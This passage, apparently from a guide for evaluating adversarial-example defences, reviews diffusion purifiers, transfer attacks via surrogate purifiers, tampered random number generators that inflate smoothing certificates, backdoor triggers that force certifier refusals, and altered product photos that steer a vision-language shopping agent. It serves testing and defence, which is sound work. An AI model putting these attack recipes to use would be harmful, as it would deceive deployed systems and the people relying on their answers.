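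NADD needs fewer than 38 denoising steps, which makes full gradients affordable. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with 20 draws per gradient and 200 rounds of PGD. They compared it with published results for DiffPure and for classifiers trained on adversarial examples, all with WRN-28-10:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 46.8% | 63.1% |
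| NADD | 90.2% | 59.5% | 71.1% |
| Best adversarially trained classifier | 87.5% | 66.0% | 63.4% |

NADD clearly improves on DiffPure in these tests, but it is less robust than the adversarially trained classifier when each defence is judged by its lower score across the two attacks (59.5% against 63.4%). This comparison is fairer because robustness depends on the best available attack. Nguyen and colleagues say that NADD beats adversarial training under AutoAttack, but that is the stronger of the two attacks against the trained classifier and the weaker one against both purifiers.

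The same caution applies to NADD's robust accuracy of 44.2% on ImageNet at 4/255, which the NADD paper calls a record. It was measured with AutoAttack, which overstated NADD's robustness on CIFAR-10 by more than 11 points relative to PGD. NADD also scored 85.2% under BPDA on CIFAR-10, almost 26 points above its PGD result, which is further evidence that BPDA is a poor test of diffusion purifiers.

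Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to NADD for future work, and there are at least two obvious candidates. The first would account for how NADD uses the input as a guide throughout the early denoising, since earlier attacks on guided purifiers failed because they left out this influence. The second is the low-frequency attack, which NADD's main experiments don't test because they use only attacks with a fixed ℓ∞ or ℓ2 bound. Until someone else has tried both, NADD's scores are best read as upper limits on its robustness.

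### What a proper test costs

These attacks are slow to run, which explains why so many evaluations took shortcuts. Against DiffPure on CIFAR-10, one round of Kassis and colleagues' attack takes about 17 seconds on an Nvidia A100 processor with 10 draws, and 53 seconds with 128. Testing 256 images for 100 rounds each would take about 5 days with 10 draws and 16 days with 128 if no attack ended early. On ImageNet, a round with 16 draws takes about two and a half minutes, so the same test could take 44 days. Stopping each attack as soon as it succeeds shortens these times considerably.

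Each CIFAR-10 experiment with DiffPure took Du and colleagues about nine days on workstations with cheaper 12 GB graphics cards. They saved the attack images, so they could try different numbers of random draws per answer without repeating the attack. A buyer can ask a supplier for its saved attack images and run this last step independently.

A faster purifier makes the defence more practical, but it also reduces the computing time needed for each round of an attack. Nguyen and colleagues report that NADD cleans an ImageNet picture in 1.08 seconds on an Nvidia H100, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure.

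Long computing times protect a system less than these totals suggest, because a tester needs hundreds of images and an attacker may need only one. At 17 seconds a round, 100 rounds on a single photograph take less than half an hour, and the attacker can run them all before contacting the system.

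## Testing whether an attack on one purifier works on others

A direct attack requires a copy of both the purifier and the classifier it protects. A defender might therefore keep the purifier secret, or pick one of several at random for each image so that the attacker doesn't know which to optimise against. Both measures work only if an attack prepared on one purifier usually fails on another. When similar purifiers are public, an attacker can use one as a surrogate, so the defender needs to know how often images that fool the surrogate also fool the secret system, which is called transfer.

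### An early defence that relied on secrecy

For *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) trained eight purifiers, kept their weights secret, and picked one at random for each test. The purifiers were autoencoders, small networks trained to reproduce their input. The attacker knew everything except the weights. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to almost zero when the defence used the autoencoder the attacker had optimised against, but stayed above 90% when it used any other. With a random choice, accuracy was about 81%, as expected if the attacker guesses right one time in eight.

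But this attack stopped as soon as an image barely fooled one autoencoder. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained 32 autoencoders of their own and optimised each image to fool all of them at once. The images fooled the defender's secret autoencoders 99% of the time on handwritten digits and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. The average ℓ2 change on CIFAR-10 was 0.45, compared with 0.30 for an attack on the unprotected classifier.

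Carlini and Wagner advised anyone relying on secrecy to test their defence by using a copy of it as the surrogate for crafting attacks. Researchers still often use an ordinary classifier instead. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), for example, crafts its images against an ordinary classifier and then runs them through DiffPure and other defences. Such tests measure the risk from an attacker who ignores purification.

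### Attacking through a public diffusion purifier

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests the stronger attacker against diffusion purifiers. Its attack, PGDTransfer, requires no access to the target purifier or its outputs. The attacker instead crafts the attack on a surrogate, which is a diffusion purifier followed by a ResNet-50 classifier. The surrogate's purifier adds noise up to step 150 and removes it in three long steps with DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise while denoising.

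The attacker runs ordinary PGD through this surrogate for 40 rounds, averaging each gradient over five random draws and changing no pixel value by more than 4/255. The attacker keeps the image with the highest loss and sends it unchanged to every target. Preparing one image takes 2.3 minutes.

Each target has a different purifier in front of the same ResNet-50. The table gives the results for 500 ImageNet-style photographs:

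| Purifier | Type | Errors on clean images | Success of PGD on the classifier alone | Success of PGDTransfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0% | 100.0% | 87.6% |
| Mean | Filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian | Noise and filter | 11.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG | Compression | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | Diffusion | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | Diffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 80.8% |
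| ContrastDiff | Diffusion | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | Diffusion | 4.4% | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | Diffusion | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% |

The paper's headline average success rate of 80.4% includes the classifier with no purifier. The average is 79.5% for the eight purifiers and 72.6% for the five diffusion models. A buyer who tested DiffPure only with attacks on the unprotected classifier would see a 6.0% success rate and miss most of the risk.

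Averaging ten draws instead of five raised the attack's success rate against DiffPure to 67.4%, and doubling the perturbation budget to 8/255 raised it to 97.8%. Even a surrogate with only one denoising step reached 57.6%.

The researchers don't report direct attacks on the diffusion targets, so their results can't show how much hiding the purifier helps. *DiffAttack* allows a rough comparison. Its direct attack at 4/255 cut DiffPure's accuracy with a ResNet-50 from 67.8% to 28.1%, a loss of about 59% of the correct answers. The researchers' transferred attack cut accuracy from 95.2% to 36.4%, a loss of about 62%. The experiments used different images and settings, but the similar losses don't suggest that hiding the purifier helped much.

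It is less clear whether a privately trained diffusion model would help. The 2026 paper lists each purifier's noise level and number of steps but does not identify its weights. If the targets used the same pretrained diffusion model as the surrogate, the experiment mainly tested different ways of running one model.

Lee and Kim found in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) that changing the sampler gives little protection. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, preparing the attack with a different sampler from the defence's raised robust accuracy by only about two to three percentage points.

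The surrogate also used the same noise level as four of the five diffusion targets. The attack still succeeded 80.8% of the time against the exception, MimicDiffusion.

### What the controls rule out

An attack can succeed on many systems without exploiting a shared weakness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* uses four controls to distinguish a shared weakness from other causes of an attack's success.

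The first is a small perturbation budget. Transfer studies often allow 16/255, which can damage a picture enough to confuse almost any classifier. The strongest attack in the study had an average transfer rate between ordinary classifiers of 71.9% at 16/255 and 14.3% at 4/255.

Targeted attacks are a further check, because general damage to an image rarely produces one chosen label out of 1,000. At 16/255, PGDTransfer produced the chosen label 62.0% to 96.6% of the time across the five diffusion purifiers, while PGD on the classifier alone did so at most 5.8% of the time. This is good evidence that a specific signal survives purification. The researchers did not report targeted attacks on purifiers at 4/255, which they consider too strict a test.

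The researchers also say they used only images that every system classified correctly before the attack, to keep ordinary mistakes out of the success rates. But the purifiers misclassified 2.2% to 13.0% of the clean images. Randomness can't explain all of these errors, because the mean filter and JPEG give the same output every time. The researchers may have checked the images only on the bare classifier. The effect on the success rates is small for most of the diffusion purifiers, under five percentage points.

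The last control tests whether transfer depends on two models having the same architecture. The researchers compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. Attacks built on the ordinary model fooled the adversarially trained one 0.4% of the time, and attacks in the other direction succeeded 5.6% of the time. Sharing an architecture is therefore not enough for an attack to transfer.

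Attacks between adversarially trained classifiers of different designs succeeded only 5.8% of the time on average. The researchers argue that these models still share weaknesses, because even direct attacks on them often fail. Dividing each transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same target gives an average of about 18%, which is much weaker evidence of a shared weakness than the purifier results. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studied 36 models and also found that attacks made on adversarially trained models transfer better, but it used a larger perturbation budget of 16/255.

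### How much depends on the classifier

The attack images also fooled the ResNet-50 87.6% of the time when it had no purifier. Most of the successful attacks therefore exploit a weakness in the classifier that the purifiers failed to remove. At most 12.4% of the images could have fooled a guarded system only because of its purifier.

Three purifiers did worse than no purifier. For the mean and Gaussian filters, errors on clean images could account for the difference. The attack's success rate was 3.6 percentage points higher against SSNI than against the bare classifier. SSNI's error rate on clean images was 2.2%, too low to explain the whole increase, so SSNI may have added a small vulnerability. Confirming this would require comparing the results image by image.

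The attacker in these experiments had an exact copy of the classifier, which may explain part of the high transfer rate. The researchers argue that a shared classifier alone does not make an attack transfer. When they kept the same classifier but used a mean or Gaussian filter as the surrogate, the attacks succeeded only 7.4% to 16.2% of the time against DiffPure, ContrastDiff, DCDefense and SSNI. MimicDiffusion was the exception among the diffusion purifiers, with success rates of 44.4% and 54.8%. A weak filter lets through fine changes that a diffusion purifier removes, so the attacker needs a surrogate that removes them too.

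The purifier experiment shows that knowing the classifier is not enough for the attack to succeed, but it does not show that the attack would work without that knowledge. Keeping the classifier private could provide considerable protection, since ordinary PGD at 4/255 transferred between non-robust classifiers only 2.8% of the time. But changes that survive purification might also affect a wider range of classifiers. At 16/255, attacks prepared on an adversarially trained Swin Transformer fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for attacks prepared on an ordinary ResNet-50. Nobody has run the purifier experiment against a system with a different classifier.

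The study also doesn't test whether attacks transfer between different types of defence, such as from an adversarially trained classifier to a purifier. An owner therefore can't use its results to predict whether combining the two would stop a transferred attack.

### What the sensitivity maps measure

To explain why attacks transfer, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* introduces adversarial sensitivity maps, which mark the parts of an image where a small change still affects a defence. For a classifier, the map comes from its gradient. Many purifiers have no usable gradient, so the researchers measure their response to random changes instead:

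1. Purify the clean image ten times and average the outputs.
2. Shift every pixel value up or down at random by 16/255, then purify the result ten times and average again.
3. Repeat the second step with five different random patterns.
4. Compare each average with the clean one.

A location gets the label 0 if its output never changes by more than 2/255. It gets −1 if the output always changes by more than that and always in the same direction, even though the input moved both ways. Every other location gets +1, meaning an attacker may be able to use it. The similarity between two maps is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical maps.

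All pairs of purifiers had positive similarity, which the researchers interpret as a shared weakness. However, two unrelated maps can also have positive similarity if most of their locations are labelled +1. If a share p of locations has the label +1 and a share q has −1, placed independently at random in each map, the expected similarity is about

(p − q)² / (p + q)

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.1, this is 0.45. The classifier maps avoid the problem because their labels follow the sign of the gradient, so positive and negative terms tend to cancel when unrelated maps are compared. Non-robust classifiers did have similarities near zero. The purifier maps need a comparable baseline, such as the similarity after shuffling the locations within one map.

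The purifier's randomness can also make pixels appear sensitive. Suppose a pixel's output varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 brightness levels. Even if the input had not changed, the difference between two ten-run averages would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 levels, which is above the threshold of 2. Building a second map from repeated runs on the clean image would show how much of the apparent sensitivity is noise.

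The maps may help an attacker choose a surrogate. The researchers recommend one with few sensitive locations, because changes that survive a strict purifier are more likely to survive others. This fits the success of DDIM and the failure of the simple filters as surrogates. But the success rates are much stronger evidence than the maps, because the similarity score between two purifiers is the same in both directions, while attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other. An attack prepared through DDIM defeated the mean filter 94.2% of the time, whereas one prepared through the mean filter defeated DiffPure only 7.4% of the time.

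### What secrecy and random switching are worth

Keeping the defence secret can help against an attacker who hasn't prepared for purification. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measured this for AI agents that read web-shop pages. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about it and 8.3% when they did. With added Gaussian noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The drops are large, although the test used only 60 pages and the lower figures are the worst results from several attacks. PGDTransfer shows that this protection is fragile, since an attacker who prepared for a diffusion purifier also defeated JPEG 82.2% of the time.

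Switching between purifiers at random does not remove a weakness they share. If a system picked one of the five diffusion purifiers in the table at random, with equal probability, the transferred attack would succeed 72.6% of the time. Always using ContrastDiff would reduce that to 58.0%.

Random switching helps an attacker who resubmits the same image, just as a purifier's random noise does. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that if a system answers correctly with probability p on each attempt, it answers correctly N times in a row with probability only pᴺ. With five purifiers, ten submissions have an 89% chance of reaching SSNI at least once. Over many attempts, the attack would therefore succeed on at least about 91% of images, so the system would be no stronger than its weakest purifier.

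A larger pool may not solve the problem. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that an attacker can often find an image that works across a moderate number of random choices, and that this image will then work on new choices too. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) reports that random switching among classifiers looked robust under standard PGD but failed against an attack designed for it.

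Choosing purifiers at random may be more useful against attackers who learn from a system's answers. *PuriDefense* (2024) purifies different patches of an image with randomly chosen purifiers to make those answers harder to exploit. This benefit does not apply to an attacker who prepares the image on a surrogate, because that attacker does not need the system's answers while preparing it.

### How to test for transfer

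An evaluator should prepare attacks on at least one public purifier of the same kind as the deployed one. For a diffusion purifier, a public diffusion model run for a few DDIM steps is a practical choice. If the deployed weights are private, the public purifier should have different weights, because testing with the same ones would not show how much keeping them private helps. If the classifier is private, at least one test should also use a different classifier.

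The evaluator must first check that the attack works on the surrogate with fresh random draws. If it fails there, its failure on the target doesn't show whether keeping the target purifier secret helps. The evaluator should then save the attack images and run them and the clean originals through the three-way comparison, without changing the images and using the deployed system's normal readout. If the system switches between purifiers at random, the evaluator should test every purifier in the pool and also try optimising against several at once, as Carlini and Wagner did.

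The report should give separate success rates for transferred and direct attacks, measured with the same images, budget and readout. If direct attacks succeed 70% of the time and transferred ones 65%, keeping the purifier secret adds almost no protection. If transferred attacks succeed only 10% of the time, secrecy helps against attacks built on that surrogate, but a better surrogate or a leaked copy of the weights could remove the advantage. At 2.3 minutes per image, preparing 500 images takes about 19 hours, far less than many direct attacks take.

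## Checking the random number generator and the option to refuse an answer

The attacks described so far work through the image, the model's weights or the training data. An attacker can also exploit the random number generator that supplies the noise, or the rule that lets a certified system refuse to answer. Accuracy tests reveal little about either. A classifier without the defence needs no random numbers and always answers, so the defence usually introduces these weaknesses.

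### What a certificate assumes about the noise

The smoothing proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian with the σ the defender chose, and that every pixel value in every noisy copy gets a fresh, independent random number. The certification code does not check either assumption. If the real noise is weaker than σ, the copies stay closer to the original and more of them get the same label. The code then calculates the radius from this larger majority and the σ in its settings, so it reports a larger radius that the proof does not support.

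If a faulty generator returns the same noise pattern for all 10,000 copies, a classifier with no randomness of its own will give the same label 10,000 times. At σ = 0.25, with a 0.1% limit on errors, a unanimous vote produces a radius of 0.80. This is the largest radius the system can issue, yet the system has tested only one distinct noisy copy. The individual numbers in the pattern could still follow a perfect bell curve, so checking their distribution alone could miss the fault.

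### Replacing the noise

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tested what an attacker could do by controlling only the random numbers. The attacker might gain this control through a tampered software library or the cloud hardware that runs the system. Cryptography has a precedent, in which the US National Security Agency put a backdoor into a random number generator that the security company RSA made the default in its encryption library.

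The experiments used 500 CIFAR-10 images and a classifier that Cohen and colleagues had trained on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25. Dahiya and colleagues first swapped the Gaussian noise for other kinds during certification. The last two columns cover only images that got the same label with the Gaussian noise and with its replacement.

| Noise | Correct answers (of 500) | Refusals (of 500) | Radius more than 1.5 times too large | Largest overstatement |
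|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 374 | 46 | – | – |
| Laplace (more extreme values) | 297 | 83 | 9% | 6 times |
| Half-normal (only positive values) | 314 | 27 | 28% | 76 times |
| Uniform | 140 | 14 | 35% | 14 times |
| Bernoulli (two possible values) | 163 | 157 | 7% | 10 times |

Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points with Laplace noise and by 12 with half-normal noise. Dahiya and colleagues describe these losses as nominal, but an owner who tracks accuracy would notice them.

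The replacements differ in strength as well as shape. By the usual definitions, the half-normal and uniform noise have standard deviations of about 0.15 and 0.14, well below the 0.25 that the certificate assumes. The Laplace and Bernoulli noise have standard deviations above 0.25, and they made most radii smaller and caused more refusals. Much of the effect may therefore come from the strength of the noise. Repeating the test with every kind of noise scaled to a standard deviation of 0.25 would show how much the shape matters.

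### Changing one bit in 64

The second attack is harder to notice. Software typically builds a Gaussian number from a random 64-bit integer. One bit sets the sign and the others set the distance from zero. Dahiya and colleagues altered PCG64, the default generator in the Python library NumPy, in three ways. One version changes only the sign bit, to turn some negative numbers positive (the "one bit in 64" in the paper's summary). The other two change more bits, to move numbers towards zero or away from it.

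The table shows how far these changes distorted the certificates and the results of two of the tests. The frequency test counts ones and zeros in the raw bits, and a good generator should pass at least 980 of 1,000 runs. The Shapiro-Wilk test checks whether the finished numbers follow a bell curve, and a p-value below 0.01 counts as a failure.

| Change to the generator | Radius more than 1.5 times too large | Frequency test, passes of 1,000 | Shapiro-Wilk p-value |
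|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 991 | 0.20 |
| Signs, strongest | 28% | 0 | below 0.000001 |
| Signs, mildest | 9% | 299 | 0.000002 |
| Towards zero, strongest | 26% | 0 | below 0.000001 |
| Towards zero, mildest | 7% | 309 | 0.045 |
| Away from zero, strongest | 4% | 0 | Not reported |

The paper's headline figure is one image's radius, which came out 81 times too large under the strongest change to the signs. That setting also cut the number of correct answers from 374 to 314. No radius in this experiment can exceed 0.80, so the image's true radius must have been below 0.01, and the system could have certified almost nothing for it even without the change.

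The mildest settings are a better guide to the risk. With the mildest change to the signs, 363 of the 374 correct answers stayed correct, but 9% of the radii compared were more than 1.5 times too large. Some of that may be sampling variation, which matters most when the radius is small. Certifying the same images twice with an untampered generator would have measured this variation, but Dahiya and colleagues report no such control.

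They also did not look for adversarial examples inside the inflated radii. They cite an ImageNet experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which an attacker found an adversarial example 17% of the time when allowed 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% at twice the radius. An inflated certificate therefore no longer rules out a successful attack, though an attack may still fail.

### Which randomness tests noticed

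The frequency test is one of 15 that NIST, the US standards institute, published for checking cryptographic generators. The paper's abstract says the NIST tests fail to detect the attack, but this is true only for short samples. On streams of a million bits, three of the tests (frequency, cumulative sums and runs) detected every altered generator. NIST recommends at least 100 bits for these three tests, but the pass rates fell clearly only above 100,000 bits.

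Longer streams make the change to the signs easier to detect. The mildest version makes every fifth negative number positive. A stream of a million bits holds 15,625 numbers, about half of them negative, so about 1,560 bits change from one to zero. In an unmodified stream, the count of ones has a standard deviation of 500. The shift is therefore about 3.1 standard deviations, which should leave a pass rate of around 29%. The measured rate was 29.9%. In a stream of 100 bits, the expected shift is less than a fifth of one bit, which is too small to detect.

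The Shapiro-Wilk test, run on 5,000 finished numbers, detected every change to the signs but missed the mildest shift towards zero. Dahiya and colleagues also tried six normality tests, repeating each one 1,000 times, and recommend using several of them on samples of about 100,000 numbers. At that size, the unaltered PCG64 generator failed one of the six.

Another reason to test an untampered generator as a reference is that the way its output is saved may cause failures. The Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator, failed all 1,000 runs of most NIST tests, which is surprising for a generator so widely used in simulations. It produces 32 bits at a time, so saving its output as 64-bit numbers would fill half of every number with zeros, which could explain the failures.

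### Checking the noise in a running system

The owner first needs to know which function draws the noise, on which processor and from what seed (the starting value that determines the whole sequence). NumPy uses PCG64 by default and the machine-learning library PyTorch uses a generator called Philox, so a test of one does not cover a system that uses the other. A hash of the weights does not cover the generator, so the owner should also record hashes of the installed libraries and the container image (the packaged software environment the system runs in). *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that the risk extends to diffusion image generators. Tampered software controlled the noise and made Stable Diffusion reproduce a chosen image exactly, without any change to its weights.

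A fixed seed makes experiments repeatable but lets anyone who knows it predict the noise. A deployed system can take a fresh, secret seed from the operating system and log it securely so an auditor can later reproduce a disputed certificate.

Dahiya and colleagues consider continuous testing impractical because the NIST suite takes hours, but much simpler checks on the finished noise would catch some of their attacks. The mildest change to the signs shifts the average of the noise by about 0.16σ. One noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 random numbers, whose average should be within a few hundredths of σ of zero. The shift is almost nine times the standard error, so checking a single copy would reveal it. Also measuring the variance would help detect changes that move numbers towards zero.

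Averages and normality tests cannot detect a generator that repeats noise with the correct distribution, so the monitor should also compare the noise in different copies of the image. It needs fixed tolerances, such as a variance within 1% of σ², instead of p-values. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 copies takes about 31 million random numbers, and a significance test on that many values can flag deviations too small to matter.

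Tampered software could also give the monitor clean numbers and the classifier altered ones. A periodic check on a separate machine is harder to evade. The owner certifies the same few hundred images on both machines, using an independently installed generator on the second, and compares the radii. Some differences will come from sampling, but consistently larger radii on one machine need an explanation. Even with an untampered generator, rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic can invalidate robustness certificates, as *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) demonstrated on linear classifiers and neural networks.

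### How a trigger forces refusals

The smoothed classifier refused to answer more often with Laplace and Bernoulli noise. Some attackers aim to cause such refusals. When a certified system cannot prove its answer, it passes the case to a fallback, such as a human reviewer, a simpler model or a rule that blocks the request. Each forced refusal uses up some of the fallback's capacity.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz built backdoors for this purpose in *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2023). Their earlier version, *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (2021), gives detailed results for handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB).

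The two certifiers tested, auto_LiRPA and DeepPoly, calculate layer by layer how far each class's score could move under any change to the input within an ℓ∞ budget, without using noise or votes. They certify the answer if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is still above the highest possible score of every other class. Otherwise the system refuses. The calculated bounds are conservative, so the system also refuses some answers that are safe.

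The trigger was a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the top left corner. In the poisoning attack, the attacker adds randomly labelled images containing the square, equal in number to 1% of the training set. The classifier cannot learn a consistent label for these images, so its class scores stay too close together for the certifier to separate.

The table gives refusal rates with auto_LiRPA for a budget of about 5 brightness levels on digits and 1.3 on traffic signs. Provable training teaches the classifier to give answers that the certifier can prove.

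| Images and training method | Clean model, normal images | Poisoned model, normal images | Poisoned model, images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 12.5% | 13.4% | 84.4% |
| Digits, adversarial | 7.9% | 8.5% | 84.3% |
| Digits, provable | 2.7% | 2.8% | 66.2% |
| Signs, ordinary | 53.3% | 61.6% | 86.9% |
| Signs, adversarial | 37.5% | 43.6% | 82.5% |
| Signs, provable | 16.8% | 17.8% | 59.2% |

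Adding the square changed the clean models' refusal rates by less than one percentage point, so the poisoning caused the increase. On digits, the refusal rate on normal images barely changed, so a buyer would have no reason to suspect anything. DeepPoly gave almost the same results on the same digit models.

The 2023 paper reports that 1% poisoning can make a model refuse up to 100% of images with the trigger. In the earlier version, the poisoned digit models reached 100% only at budgets of about 10 and 13 levels, where the clean models already refused 66% to 96% of the same images. The largest increase from poisoning was 77 percentage points, at the budget in the table.

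Some of these refusals were useful. Accuracy on digits with the trigger fell to about 30% for the models with ordinary and adversarial training, so the certifier was often withholding a wrong answer. An attacker who trains the model directly can avoid this drop in accuracy. In one such experiment, the classifier still identified 98.6% of the triggered digits correctly on average, but at the largest budget the certifier could not prove any of the answers, so it withheld them all even though nearly all were correct. It refused only 5.9% of normal digits.

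Provable training sometimes failed in the opposite way, with the model certifying wrong answers instead of refusing. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that a trigger has failed. At the largest budget, the poisoned model refused only 6.4% of triggered digits, but the five models trained this way, one for each budget, averaged 8.8% accuracy on such images. Even if all the correct answers came from the largest-budget model, more than half of the answers it certified would have been wrong.

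Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing backdoor defences on a poisoned digit classifier. Two detectors, Neural Cleanse and Trojan Network Detection, missed the backdoor, probably because they are designed to find triggers that favour one class. The third defence, removing three quarters of the neurons in one layer, cut the refusal rate on triggered digits from 84.4% to 62.0%, still far above the 9.2% on normal digits.

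### What carries over to a diffusion defence

Neither main study used a diffusion denoiser. Dahiya and colleagues certified a classifier trained on noisy images, and Lorenz and colleagues tested fairly small networks. On a network with six convolutional layers, auto_LiRPA certified only 20% of normal traffic signs at 1.3 brightness levels, so this kind of certifier is probably impractical for a diffusion model with hundreds of millions of weights.

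The proof behind smoothing covers the denoiser and classifier together, so adding a diffusion denoiser does not remove the need for Gaussian noise. An attacker who can make the vote close can still force a refusal.

Experiments are needed to show how much altered noise would inflate the radii of a diffusion-based system. The denoiser runs at a timestep matched to σ. It could plausibly handle unfamiliar noise so badly that accuracy collapses and exposes the attack, or clean up weak noise so well that the vote becomes more unanimous.

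An experiment would also need to test whether a backdoored denoiser can reliably force refusals. Lorenz and colleagues think similar backdoors are likely to work against smoothing but did not test this, and the DIFF2 results do not count refusals separately.

A purifier such as DiffPure provides no certificate for altered noise to inflate. Weaker noise would still hide less of the attacker's pattern, and predictable noise would let the attacker optimise against the exact noise the system will use. It is unknown how much accuracy a purifier would lose with the altered generators.

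### How many refusals the fallback must handle

The refusal rate on ordinary test images is a poor guide to the capacity that the fallback needs. In an invented example, a system refuses 2% of normal inputs and every input with a trigger. If 30% of traffic carries the trigger, the share that reaches the fallback is

0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 1.00 = 0.314

or 31.4% of all cases, almost 16 times the normal rate. If the trigger worked 84.4% of the time, as it did on digits with ordinary training, the share would be 26.7%.

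For a system that receives 100,000 images a day, reviews would rise from 2,000 to 31,400. At 30 seconds each, the daily work would rise from about 17 hours to 262. A team that can review 5,000 cases a day would fall behind by 26,400 a day. Only 1,400 of the refused cases would be normal, and if the team took cases in order of arrival, it would reach about 220 of those on the first day. If the attacker's images came on top of the usual 100,000 instead of replacing some of them, the fallback would receive nearly 45,000 cases.

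An automatic fallback can handle the volume of refusals but may give worse answers. Suppose the main system is right on 95% of the cases it answers and a simpler fallback is right on 70%. Overall accuracy would then fall from 94.5% at a 2% refusal rate to about 87% at 31.4%. The trigger also lets an attacker choose which model handles their image, so the owner should test the fallback against attacks as well.

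Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* that an attacker can degrade a certified model's performance without a backdoor, by changing its inputs. With smoothing, moving an image by some ℓ2 distance reduces its certified radius by at most that distance, apart from sampling error. So if a system refuses any image with a radius below 0.5, an attacker who can move images by 0.5 cannot force it to refuse those with a radius of at least 1.0. If 60% of test images have a radius of at least 0.5 and 45% have at least 1.0, the refusal rate is 40% without an attack and at most 55% with one.

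This limit does not cover a larger trigger, and nobody can measure the refusal rate for a trigger they don't know. Lorenz and colleagues therefore advise designing the fallback to handle the system's full load. If human reviewers cannot handle that many cases, the owner can limit how many refused cases each sender may submit and reserve some review time for established users. An alarm on the refusal rate would give early warning, since a jump from 2% to 31% is obvious within a few hundred images.

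The owner also has to decide in advance what happens when the queue is full. An attacker who floods the queue can shut out legitimate users if the system blocks the remaining cases, or bypass the certificate check if it releases the classifier's unproven answers.

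## Combining the checks into a decision

Comparing a hash takes seconds, while a full set of direct attacks can occupy a processor for weeks, so it makes sense to run the quickest checks first and stop at the first clear failure. The owner also has to make some choices before the attacks begin, because changing the system halfway through means restarting the tests.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* applies most of these steps to a single system, a shopping agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both pictures and text as input. The agent looks at a 960 × 540 pixel web page showing five products and picks the one the user asked for. The attacker sells one of the other products and alters its photo so that the agent picks it instead. In a second task, TextVQA, the agent answers questions about photographs that contain text.

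The purifier, Divide-and-Conquer (DC), adds more noise to the 15% of the image that the model responds to most strongly and less to the rest. It normally uses 200 denoising steps, but the researchers also ran a version with four.

### State the claim and the attacker

The claim that a defence "stops adversarial examples" is too vague to test because it doesn't describe the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards institute NIST, provides a standard vocabulary for doing so. It classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the shop, the attack happens while the agent is running, and the attacker wants to sell one particular product. The attacker can change pixel values in that product's photo by up to 64 brightness levels, and knows the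 agent's model but not its purifier.

Vassilev and colleagues want to give later standards and practice guides a common language. The owner still has to decide what score is good enough. Suppose the shop's owner sets three limits before testing:

- The purifier may cost at most 5 points of accuracy on unaltered inputs (its clean cost).
- The agent must choose correctly on at least 70% of pages under an adaptive attack.
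- An answer may take at most 10 seconds.

These limits are invented, but they show how the study's results would affect a decision.

The choice of attack can reverse the result of a test. JPEG compression and blurring kept the agent's accuracy at 95.0% to 96.7% against a published attack limited to 8 levels, but at only 28.3% to 31.7% against stronger changes designed to survive a website's image processing. A shift of 64 levels is visible, but a seller's photo doesn't have to be flawless, and two annotators identified the products in the altered photos at least as accurately as in the originals. A supplier who tested only the weaker attack hasn't shown that the defence works against the stronger one, and the owner should not proceed without new tests.

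### Measure the system without the purifier

The owner can do this before downloading any weights. Without a defence, the prepared attacks made the agent choose the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages, so its accuracy was at most 28.3%.

The test should include any processing the images already go through. The researchers imitated a website that shrinks each photo to half size, compresses it and enlarges it again. This cut the number of pages on which one group of attacks succeeded from 41 to 2. Another group, designed to survive such processing, still succeeded on 31. If the existing system already meets the owner's limits against realistic attacks, there is no reason to add a purifier.

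The next options to consider are simple defences such as JPEG compression, fewer brightness levels or added noise. They need no second network, but a fair comparison has to include how much they reduce accuracy on unaltered pages. With the harshest JPEG setting, accuracy was 68.3% under attack and fell by 7.5 points on unaltered pages. With a milder setting, quality 60, accuracy was 40.0% under attack and fell by 3.0 points on unaltered pages.

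The researchers therefore matched the defences by how much accuracy they lost on clean inputs. For each simple defence, they chose the setting with the largest loss that did not exceed the purifier's. Against the attacks that survive website processing, four-step DC kept 85.0% accuracy and the best matched simple defence kept 40.0%. The undefended agent scored at most 38.3% against the same attacks, so the simple defences hardly helped.

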